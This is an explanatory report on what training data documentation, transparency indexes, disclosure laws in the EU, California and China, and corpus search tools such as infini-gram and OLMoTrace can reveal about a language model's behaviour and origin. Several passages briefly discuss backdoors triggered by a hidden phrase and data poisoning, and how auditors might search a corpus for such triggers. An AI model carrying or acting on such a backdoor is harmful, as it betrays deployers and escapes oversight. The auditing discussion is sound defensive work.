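# What training data documentation and audits can show about a language model's behaviour and origin

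## What training data documentation is and what it is asked to prove

Training data documentation is a written account of where the text used to train a language model came from and how the developer selected and processed it. An audit is an outsider's attempt to check that account against the data, the training code or the finished model. Developers, buyers and governments rely on both to judge how a model is likely to behave and who has influenced it. Much of the recent debate concerns capable models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download.

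A company outside China might want a language model to sort letters from its customers, and might find a suitable one from a Chinese developer. If the model is open-weight, the developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The company can then copy the weights to its own servers and run the model without the developer's app or online service. Many organisations face this choice. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for US developers. Of the new models adapted from existing ones and posted there in September 2025, 63% were based on a Chinese model. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since nobody can count the copies that run on private machines.

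Before installing the model, the company's security staff want to know what text the developer trained it on and why it answers as it does. They also want to know whether it has hidden behaviours, such as one that appears only when a letter contains a certain phrase, and who outside the company can still access it once it is running. Documentation can directly show what the training text was. Staff can only infer from it why the model answers as it does and whether it has hidden behaviours, and they can learn almost nothing from it about outside access.

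### How text becomes weights

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a corpus, a body of text that may hold trillions of words. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training software then shifts all the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. In its simplest form the rule is

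θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇Lₜ(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, Lₜ for the model's error on the batch of text at that step, ∇Lₜ for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for a small step size. Post-training adjusts the same weights in much the same way, but with other material: example answers, people's preferences between two answers, or rewards for completing a task. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates how open models are, describes pretraining as the stage that builds up a model's concepts from huge collections of web text. Fine-tuning, the term Blankvoort uses for the later stage, shapes the model for a role such as that of a helpful assistant.

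The finished weights are therefore the starting weights plus the sum of all these small adjustments. The individual adjustments cannot be recovered from that sum, just as a column of figures cannot be recovered from its total. Recovery is even harder here because millions of documents raised and lowered the same weights, and the size of each change depended on the earlier ones. The company can have all the model's weights and still have no list of sources. A model may recite a passage that occurred many times in its corpus, and a tester who already suspects that a particular text was there can sometimes confirm it, but these methods identify only single passages and cannot produce a full list of sources.

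A complete list of a language model's training sources would not let anyone calculate its answers. The Open Source Initiative, the American organisation that maintains the standard definition of open source software, points out in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* on AI that language models develop their behaviour in often unpredictable ways, and that even their creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably.

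Developers frequently publish their fine-tuning data but not their pretraining data, which is why the European index scores the two separately. A developer who starts from somebody else's fine-tuned model also inherits the effects of every dataset in that model's history, and Blankvoort finds that developers often claim full openness while leaving out parts of this history. If the Chinese model avoids a political subject, the cause may be its pretraining corpus, a much smaller set of example answers, or the training of an earlier model it was built on.

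### Datasheets and model cards

The practice of documenting training data in a standard form goes back to *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). It borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper lists questions for the makers of a dataset about its motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. For example, it asks who paid for the dataset, whether it is a sample of something larger, whether the people who appear in it consented, and whether the makers kept the raw data. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the answers, because they wanted makers to think about their choices while they could still change them.

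Later that year, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed a companion record of one or two pages for the trained model. Its main purpose was to report performance separately for different groups of people, so that a buyer could see, for instance, whether a smile detector worked worse on older faces. Training data was a smaller part of the record. The paper said this section "may not be possible to provide in practice" and asked for only minimal information where a developer would not give more. From the start, the template also included a line for the person or organisation behind the model, from which readers might infer possible conflicts of interest.

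Neither format was meant as a test. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains, and that they did not design it to track data provenance. Their worked examples, a set of face photographs and a set of film reviews, were small enough for the makers to know well. Nobody has read a whole pretraining corpus, so even an honest developer who fills in a datasheet for one is describing the output of collection and filtering programs.

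*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises organisations to admit no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet. In practice, documentation is uneven. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a survey of public datasets, found that makers most often described the uses of their data, followed by the motivation for creating it. They least often described how they had collected and processed it, which is what the company would most like to know.

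### Four levels of disclosure

A developer who does document a corpus still has to decide how much to reveal. Blankvoort distinguishes four levels.

A list of data sources says where the text came from, such as a web crawl, an encyclopedia and a code repository. It is mainly useful for assessing rights, since a newspaper, for example, can see whether the developer took text from its site. The exact data mixture also gives the proportion of each source, which researchers need for what Blankvoort calls theoretical evaluation. Two corpora with identical source lists could differ greatly in content, with Chinese state news making up 2% of one and 40% of the other.

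The filtering methodology describes the rules the developer used to discard text, for example because it was duplicate, badly written or offensive, and helps other teams replicate the work. Blankvoort considers the full dataset useful mainly for open-source development. It also helps auditors, because outsiders need the full dataset to read the documents, search them for a suspicious phrase, or train a second model on an altered copy and compare the two models.

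Even a full dataset, if published without its filtering rules, doesn't show what the developer removed, and a gap in a corpus can matter as much as its contents. Blankvoort would like to see all four disclosures together but finds this rare, and the index accepts any one of them as satisfactory. A model with an "open data" rating may therefore offer the company only a source list. Open licences also call for caution, because many datasets released under them contain copyrighted text that the compilers had no right to license. Blankvoort advises anyone who relies on a model with this rating to check whether its data are open enough for their purpose.

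### Open weights, open source and the dispute over data

The developer of an open-weight model does not have to disclose its training data at any of these levels. A fully open model is released with its weights, training data and training code. Well-known examples are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Full openness may not last, though. A copyright dispute led to the removal of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia.

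The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI falls between these two categories. The Initiative's board approved version 1.0 in October 2024, after consulting more than 100 participants from 27 countries, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). The definition requires a developer to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", but not the data themselves. "Data information" means enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system: where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can find or buy whatever is available. The Initiative's answers to questions are stricter than the definition. Under them, developers must share any data that the law lets others copy and pass on. They need only point to data that outsiders can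 inspect or buy, and describe in detail data that nobody may share, such as patient records.

The Initiative's reasons are mostly legal. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written in defence of an earlier draft, it observed that sharing the Pile appeared to be lawful in Japan and was under litigation in the United States. If the definition required the dataset, Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, might be open source only in Japan. European law permits developers to train on copyrighted works under certain exceptions but does not give them a right to redistribute those works. A developer who publishes a corpus also risks lawsuits that a competitor who used the same text secretly may escape, because plaintiffs would find that use much harder to prove. There is a practical reason too, since some training methods, such as federated learning, leave the data with their owners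 and never create a dataset. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla also defended the definition, arguing that its requirement already goes further than what many supposedly open models provide, as The New Stack reported in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024).

Critics thought the definition gave up too much. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, called its release the moment that software freedom advocates had feared for decades. The objection that matters most for auditing appeared on the Open Source Initiative's own forum, in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*. Defenders of the definition had compared missing training data to the proprietary system libraries on which a free program may depend. The post replied that anyone can run the text editor Emacs on Apple's operating system and verify what it does, whereas a model's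 output is tied to its training data in a way that a program's output is not tied to a library. A year later, FOSS Force (2025) found no change in the positions of two early critics, Amanda Brock of the British group OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition for software. Perens noted that the new definition was supposed to curb false claims of openness and that the Initiative was still complaining of them. Two years after the release, the Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) opened a series of meetings on the definition's future.

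The legal difficulties are real and explain why a conscientious developer might withhold data, but they do not make the resulting model any easier to check. The Initiative's own article, *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), argues that weights alone do not let a user find out why a model gave a certain output. As proof of the benefits of open source, it cites a study in which researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and observed what the model memorised and forgot. Those researchers used the full dataset and saved copies of the model from different points in training. The text of the definition requires neither, so a model can meet it without being open enough for such an experiment.

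### Four meanings of provenance

"Provenance" can refer to any of several facts about where a model comes from, and the company needs to distinguish four of them.

| Meaning | What it refers to | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The organisation that released the model, whose country usually passes for the model's nationality | The release itself, the licence, company records |
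| Lineage | The earlier models whose weights or outputs went into this one | Release notes that name a parent model, comparison of weights or behaviour |
| Data provenance | The sources of the training data and what the developer did to them | Dataset documentation, the corpus, the processing code |
| Operational control | The power to host, update or switch off the running model, or to see its users' data | Hosting contracts, network settings, update channels |

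*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) sets out a fuller scheme with six parts: organisational attribution, model-weight provenance, data provenance, model-mediated training influence, operational control, and behavioural characteristics. The paper comes from the technology company Cisco and VAIL, a firm that compares models by their behaviour. It divides what the table calls lineage into descent and influence. It counts a model as descended from another if it inherited the other's weights or if its developer formally distilled it from the other, meaning that the developer trained it to reproduce the other's outputs. If the developer only used another model to write some of the training text or to grade answers, the paper counts that as influence. Behaviour differs from the other five parts because a resemblance between two models may be evidence of a common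 origin but is not itself a common origin.

These facts often point to different countries. Some of the Nemotron models that the American company NVIDIA publishes began as weights from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Chang and colleagues tested whether such ancestry remains detectable. A buyer who rejects Qwen because it is Chinese and installs one of those Nemotron models instead is still using a model derived from Qwen. Conversely, if the letter-sorting company runs a Chinese model on its own machines, with no update channel and no way for data to leave, the publisher may have no access to it.

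The evidence needed depends on the concern. A government that wants to enforce sanctions or favour domestic suppliers can go by the publisher's country without examining the technology. Chang and colleagues match fears of remote access, data theft or a sudden loss of service with evidence about hosting, updates and ownership, and fears of inherited flaws with lineage, data provenance and direct tests of the model. The company's network engineers can therefore deal with outside access without information about training data. They cannot deal with hidden behaviour in the same way, because a backdoor, a behaviour that lies dormant until its trigger appears, is stored in the weights and needs no connection to the model's maker.

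### From documentation to behaviour

Suppose the company now notices that the model speaks warmly of Chinese government policy, and finds Chinese state newspapers in the developer's list of sources. It would be natural to treat the one as the explanation of the other. The argument needs four premises:

1. The account is true. The corpus contains what the developer wrote that it contains.
2. The developer used the data. This model, and not just some earlier or smaller version, came from that corpus.
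3. The data caused the behaviour. Without the newspapers, the model would answer differently.
4. Nothing else did. The warmth does not come from post-training, from a parent model or from instructions that the surrounding software adds to each request.

Each premise can fail even if the ones before it hold. A developer can describe a corpus accurately but train the model on a different one, or add material that the description omits. The newspapers can be in the training data but make no measurable difference. Or they can make some difference, but less than a few thousand example answers do, so that a new model trained without the newspapers would still praise the government.

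Buyers more often argue in the opposite direction, concluding that they can trust a model because they found nothing alarming in the corpus. This argument also assumes that the account is true and that the developer used the data it describes. It depends heavily on the claim that nothing outside the documented corpus shaped the model, and it adds a new premise, that someone reading the corpus would recognise harmful data.

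## What developers disclose about training data

A company can reason from training data to a model's behaviour only if the developer has described the data, and most large developers describe very little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of what developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no test of whether the company has published a particular piece of information about its main model. Twenty of the indicators concern data. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired the data, three cover how the company processed it, and five cover its properties, such as its size and the languages in it.

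Seven companies filled in reports for the researchers. For the other six, which included both Chinese companies, the researchers collected public documents themselves. Two researchers independently scored every indicator for every company and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies could then respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised scores by almost ten points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into responding.

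The 13 companies surveyed scored an average of just under 41 out of 100 for transparency. IBM scored 95, the highest in the survey's three years, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies scored lowest on data properties, where eight of the 13 earned none of the five available points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the survey team, reports that only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and gave outside parties such as auditors access to it.

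### Why the average fell

In 2024 the average was 58. Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, modified, split or merged old ones to produce another 36, and left only nine unchanged. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in post-training.

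The change in which companies were included had a larger effect on the average. Nine companies appear in both years, and their scores fell by only five to six points on average. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average. Nobody rescored the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules, or the newcomers under the old ones, so the exact effect of the stricter indicators is unknown.

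The stricter rules cannot fully explain the score changes even among the nine companies, since IBM gained 31 points under them and the American company Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and the French company Mistral lost 37. Mistral's main model was open-weight in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral also stopped writing its own report, and reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers assembled. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

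Some companies published less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as the owner of the computers it trained on. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

### Chinese and American developers side by side

The table gives the 2025 results for the two Chinese and nine American companies, with the published percentages for data converted into points.

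| Company | Country | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | US | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| Anthropic | US | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | US | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | US | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | US | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Midjourney | US | 14 | 0 | 0 |
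| xAI | US | 14 | 0 | 0 |

IBM and Writer disclosed far more about their data than either Chinese company, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The other seven American companies averaged two points out of 12 for data acquisition, the same as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The two Chinese companies scored slightly higher than those seven on data properties because both published the size of their corpora, while only Meta did among the seven. The American companies' higher total scores come mostly from other subjects, such as how people use the models and what the companies do after release.

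The comparison may be slightly unfair to the Chinese companies, because neither wrote its own report. Wan and colleagues tried to compensate by having a Chinese speaker do an extra search. Google, Amazon and OpenAI wrote their own reports and still earned few points for data.

Companies gave various reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Google argued that details of its sources could help someone poison the data by planting harmful text where a developer will collect it. Wan and colleagues add the risk of copyright lawsuits. IBM faces the same pressures but earned every point for data. The researchers conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how highly a company prioritises it. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, whose staff are more likely than ordinary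 users to ask about training data.

### What happens from one release to the next

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) tested whether a buyer who finds good documentation for one model can assume that it covers the next model of the same name. They assessed 41 entries from 17 model families against the 24 indicators in the 2025 Index that bear on pretraining. An entry is a single model or a group of models that the developer documented together. Twenty-seven entries were open-weight. The other 14, including OLMo and Pythia, came with substantial training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, and correspond roughly to fully open models.

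No entry met all 24 criteria. The open-weight entries averaged 5.19 and none scored above 10, while the fully open entries averaged 16.07 and none scored below 14. Islam and Zaman warn that their method partly produces this gap, because they used the release of code and data both to sort the entries and to score them. Four indicators on data from the developer's own customers and data licensed from other companies also widen the gap, because a developer can earn credit by stating that it used none. Nearly all the fully open entries earned these four points, and almost no open-weight entry did. These four indicators, together with those for training code and replicable data, account for slightly over half of the difference between the averages.

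Developers reported some facts much more often than others. They described the stages of training for all 41 entries and gave the size of the corpus for 37, but only five of those 37 also had an adequate breakdown by language or subject. The letter-sorting company could therefore expect to learn how many trillions of tokens a model had processed, but probably not what proportion of them were in Chinese or came from newspapers. Among the open-weight entries, developers gave the purpose of each data-cleaning step for 14, but enough detail about how they carried it out for only six.

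Islam and Zaman then compared each entry with the next one in its family, which gave 24 comparisons across ten families. The score fell in 11 of them, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. They counted 38 losses and 28 gains on individual indicators.

The OLMo family shows why they counted indicators as well as totals. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, and a reader who saw only those numbers might conclude that nothing had changed. In fact both models met 14 of the criteria and neither met four others. The remaining six changed:

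| Information | OLMo 2 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the web crawler and how sites can opt out | Not met | Met |
| Proportions of the data by subject or type of source | Not met | Met |
| Type and number of processors | Not met | Met |
| Amount of computation in the final training run | Met | Not met |
| Owner of the computers | Met | Not met |
| Earlier models from which this one derives | Met | Not met |

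OLMo 3's documentation is more useful to a buyer who cares about the corpus, and OLMo 2's is more useful to one who cares about lineage. OLMo 3 was the only one of the 41 entries to meet the criterion on crawling. A plain statement that OLMo 3 derived from no other model would have earned it the point in the last row, but Islam and Zaman found nothing that met the criterion. The missing point does not imply that OLMo 3 has a concealed parent.

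Meta's disclosures for Llama have been less consistent. For the first Llama, Meta named seven sources and gave the share of each, from 67% for the web archive Common Crawl to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 3.1, it gave only four broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Chinese newspapers, for example, could count as either general knowledge or multilingual text. The total score still rose from 6 for Llama 2 to 8 for Llama 3.1, because Meta again explained how it had processed the data.

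DeepSeek's first three entries scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. DeepSeek-V3 no longer earned credit for explaining how its data was processed, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash earned credit only for disclosing the size of the corpus, the training stages and their objectives. Alibaba's Qwen fell from 5 to 3 and returned to 5 with Qwen 3. Alibaba gained those two points by naming the owner of the computers and the models that Qwen 3 derived from, but it did not regain the two points it had lost for data processing.

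Western open-weight developers did not do consistently better. Google's Gemma 3 scored 4, while the last entry for Microsoft's Phi scored 3, as did Mistral's Ministral 3. None of these models, nor Llama 3.1, earned any of the seven points for disclosing how the developer acquired its pretraining data. In this sample, how well a model is documented is much more closely associated with whether its developer chose to release training data and code than with the developer's country.

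### What a score of zero or one means

Islam and Zaman found that none of the 41 entries met the criterion on overlap between training data and test data. Overlap matters because a model whose training data included the questions in an exam may score well without being able to answer new ones. To meet the criterion, a developer must measure overlap for every capability test whose results it reports, and explain the method. For Llama 3.1, Meta searched for matching runs of eight tokens and published results for important tests, but left some out, so it scored zero. Wan and colleagues also found no company that met this criterion. A zero means that a developer did not report overlap in full, but it may still have published something useful.

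A model can score zero on a criterion even when its training data is completely public. Anyone can download OLMo's corpus, yet no OLMo model earned the point for outside access, presumably because the criterion requires the developer to name an independent party with direct access to the data. None of the 14 fully open entries met the criterion on languages either. An outsider could run a language detector over the corpus and calculate the proportions, but that is different from the developer reporting them.

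When a model loses a point that an earlier release earned, this doesn't show that the developer changed its practice or withdrew a document. Islam and Zaman credited earlier documentation only if the developer said that it still applied. If a developer used the same filtering program for two models but described it only in the first report, the second model lost the point. A buyer still can't tell from the second report whether the method stayed the same or changed without disclosure. Islam and Zaman recommend that each release list which earlier descriptions still hold.

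A score of one means only that the scorers found a sufficiently specific statement. They did not compare it with the corpus or the weights, so a detailed but false list of sources would also earn the point. To check whether a list is true, researchers have to examine the data or test the model.

The scoring has its own weaknesses. Islam and Zaman used ChatGPT to extract the evidence and propose scores, then each checked the results in turn. Because the second checker could see the first's decisions, they could not calculate an independent rate of agreement, whereas Wan and colleagues could. An entry that covered several models earned a point if there was evidence about any one of them. Islam and Zaman also excluded post-training, so a buyer could learn nothing about post-training data even from a perfect score of 24.

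### The European Union's public summary

Governments have begun to require some of this information. Under the European Union's AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content, wherever they are based. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. The Act therefore asks for a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed.

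The EU's AI Office published the six-page template in July 2025. In the first part, the developer identifies itself, the model and the general kinds of data. The second part covers public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, data from users, synthetic data (text that other models generated) and any other sources. The third covers how the developer respected copyright owners' refusals and removed illegal content. For scraped material, the developer lists the top 10% of web domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper can check the list for its own domain, but a small website that contributed a few pages will probably not appear.

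The duty began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the AI Office enforce it from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025.

Early compliance was poor. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from other developers, covering Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss model family Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and an image model from Bria. They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not claim to be the required summary. The search took place more than six months before enforcement could begin, so it shows how developers behaved without the threat of a penalty.

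Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents against 242 questions. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. The Phi-4 document's response on whether public data had gone into the model was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not answer the question.

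Some summaries received high marks but revealed little about the data. Bria scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, about which the template asks relatively little. Bielik's summary described the model as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, but Blankvoort and colleagues had found no summary from Mistral. Readers could learn about the Polish legal and administrative text that Bielik's makers added, but had no corresponding summary of the data used to train the original model.

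### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and treats training data disclosure as a matter of consumer information. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that a developer must cover on its website. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data points, the number of data points (which can be given as a range), and the purpose the data serve in the system. The developer must also disclose whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, whether it bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic data.

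The law covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no general exemption for open-weight models. It also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. If the letter-sorting company fine-tuned its Chinese model and offered the result to the public in California, it might have to describe training data it had never seen.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published disclosures about their training data. OpenAI's groups the data into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) judges Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed of the three, but finds none specific enough to guarantee protection for personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train their models.

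xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the required level of detail is too vague, and that even a partial account of its sources would tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that it asks only for high-level facts about a product and that xAI has not identified a particular trade secret it would have to publish. The state has also told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

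On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less than political speech, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. That appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case. The constitutional questions remain open, and developers must still publish their summaries.

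Both sides' arguments depend on how detailed the summaries are. California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where a system's biases might come from. An entry as broad as "public material" would hardly help with either, but a summary detailed enough to help would come closer to revealing the sources that xAI wants to protect.

### China's security standard

China's rules are mainly about controlling content. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024, applies to companies that offer such services to the public in China. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

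The 2024 document requires a developer to check each source before collecting from it, and not to collect from it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules. The developer must check again after collection and discard the source if it exceeds the same limit. Assessors then read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must pass. They also run automated checks, such as keyword searches and classifiers, on at least a tenth of the corpus, where 98% must pass. The list of risks they look for begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state system, and also includes violence, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

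A random sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate the overall share of such content. If 4% of the corpus were unacceptable, the sample would usually give a figure within about 0.6 percentage points of that. It is far too small to find rare items. The chance of drawing at least one item that makes up a fraction *p* of the corpus is

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰

For an item that occurs once in 100,000 documents, this is about 4%. A developer could easily meet the manual standard even if its corpus contained a large number of such documents.

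Unlike the European and Californian rules, the Chinese standard requires someone to read a sample of the data. But the developer may carry out the assessment itself, and the results go to the authorities, not to the public. Passing the assessment also does little to address a foreign buyer's concerns, and removing text hostile to the Chinese state may even tilt the corpus towards the government's views.

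Suppose the letter-sorting company's model was trained on Chinese state newspapers. A European summary would list their web domains if they ranked among the largest sources, but it would not have to show how much text each one supplied. A Californian summary as general as OpenAI's would include them under public material without naming them. A Chinese assessor would probably pass them without comment, since the standard is meant to keep out text the authorities object to.

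## Searching a corpus and tracing answers to documents

Disclosure scores and legal summaries depend on what developers choose to write. If a developer also publishes the corpus, outsiders can examine the text itself. They can count how often a phrase occurs, work out which websites supplied the most text, or look for the source of a sentence the model produced. Researchers have searched a public corpus for Chinese state media, for example. With a closed corpus, outsiders have to infer these things from the model's responses.

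Some public corpora come with records that make searching easier. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens of text that is either out of copyright or openly licensed. Most documents have a source address and a licence listed, so a user can select only the French public-domain newspapers, for example. Like the Pile, several datasets discussed in the paper went offline after copyright complaints or the discovery of illegal images, so other researchers could not repeat earlier work.

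### Exact search over trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus for every query would be far too slow. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a suffix array, an index designed for counting strings in very long texts. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. The index lists the starting position of every suffix, sorted alphabetically by suffix.

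Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the six-letter text "aabaca". Its suffixes, in alphabetical order, are:

| Row | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

The computer stores the original text and the last column. Suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other in the list, so a program can count a string by finding the first and last rows that begin with it. For "a", these are rows 1 and 4, so "a" occurs four times, at positions 6, 1, 2 and 4. Only row 3 begins with "ab", so that string occurs once. To find the right rows, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the string comes earlier or later in alphabetical order, discards the wrong half and repeats. Searching a trillion rows takes about 40 steps.

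Infini-gram does the same with tokens instead of letters. Liu and colleagues indexed four public corpora with a combined five trillion tokens. A single machine with 128 processors indexed one of them, RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days. That index takes up about 10 terabytes of disk, and counting a phrase's occurrences takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase.

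If the letter-sorting company suspects that a particular phrase triggers hidden behaviour in a fully open model, it can find every copy of that phrase in the corpus almost instantly. Finding none rules out only that exact wording. The company has to search separately for different spellings or a Chinese translation, and it can search only for phrases it has thought of.

### What surveys of public corpora found

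An auditor can also measure a corpus as a whole, without searching for a particular phrase. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten public corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. They combined a search engine with programs that scan a whole corpus and count features such as document lengths, web domains and repeated text.

Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama were exact duplicates of others. In the Pile the share was over 60%, partly because its makers had deliberately included some sources several times. In OSCAR, another web corpus, the most common duplicate was a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, which occurred 1.8 million times. C4 contained no exact duplicates because its makers had removed them. However, the researchers used unusual peaks in document length to find large groups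 of C4 pages that websites had generated from a single template.

The survey also looked for personal data. RedPajama contained an estimated 35 million email addresses and 70 million phone numbers, and the English part of a larger web corpus, mC4, contained about 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. Elazar and colleagues searched for character patterns typical of each kind of data and checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. In RedPajama, 94% of the apparent phone numbers they checked were real, compared with 66% in mC4. These counts are less certain than counts of a fixed phrase because they depend on how well the pattern identifies the intended data.

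Elazar and colleagues then searched four of the corpora for the questions in 82 public test sets. They counted a question as present if a single document contained all its parts, such as both sentences of a pair that the model has to compare. They did not find 67 of the test sets. RedPajama contained more than half the questions from eight of the other 15, including every question in COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects. Islam and Zaman found that no developer in their sample had fully reported this kind of overlap. Outsiders can measure it in a public corpus without the developer's help, although a search for exact wording will miss rephrased questions.

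These surveys showed that even the makers of a corpus can be wrong about what it contains. Elazar and colleagues report that their tools exposed bugs in the program meant to remove duplicates from Dolma, a corpus the Allen Institute for AI was then preparing.

### OLMoTrace, step by step

Corpus surveys start from the data, but an auditor puzzled by a particular answer would rather start from that answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends infini-gram to take an answer from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models and show training documents that share wording with it. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the largest model it supported at launch, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. It works in five steps.

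1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and that it cannot extend without losing the match. A stretch may not begin or end in the middle of a word, or run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to match by chance. To estimate this, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a stretch, so long stretches and rare words give the lowest values. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, or about 23 for an answer of average length.
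3. It retrieves up to ten passages from the training data for each stretch. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a long-established search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's question together with the model's answer.

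The user sees the answer with the matching text highlighted and the documents listed beside it. In one example in the paper, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can open a web page in the corpus that contains the same words. In another, the model solves a math competition problem, and a line of its calculation also appears in the post-training data.

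Liu and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. Search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds on average. They also measured the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 for a different topic to 3 for a direct match. The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63% of the first documents scored 2 or 3, and the rest were off topic, too general or too thin to judge.

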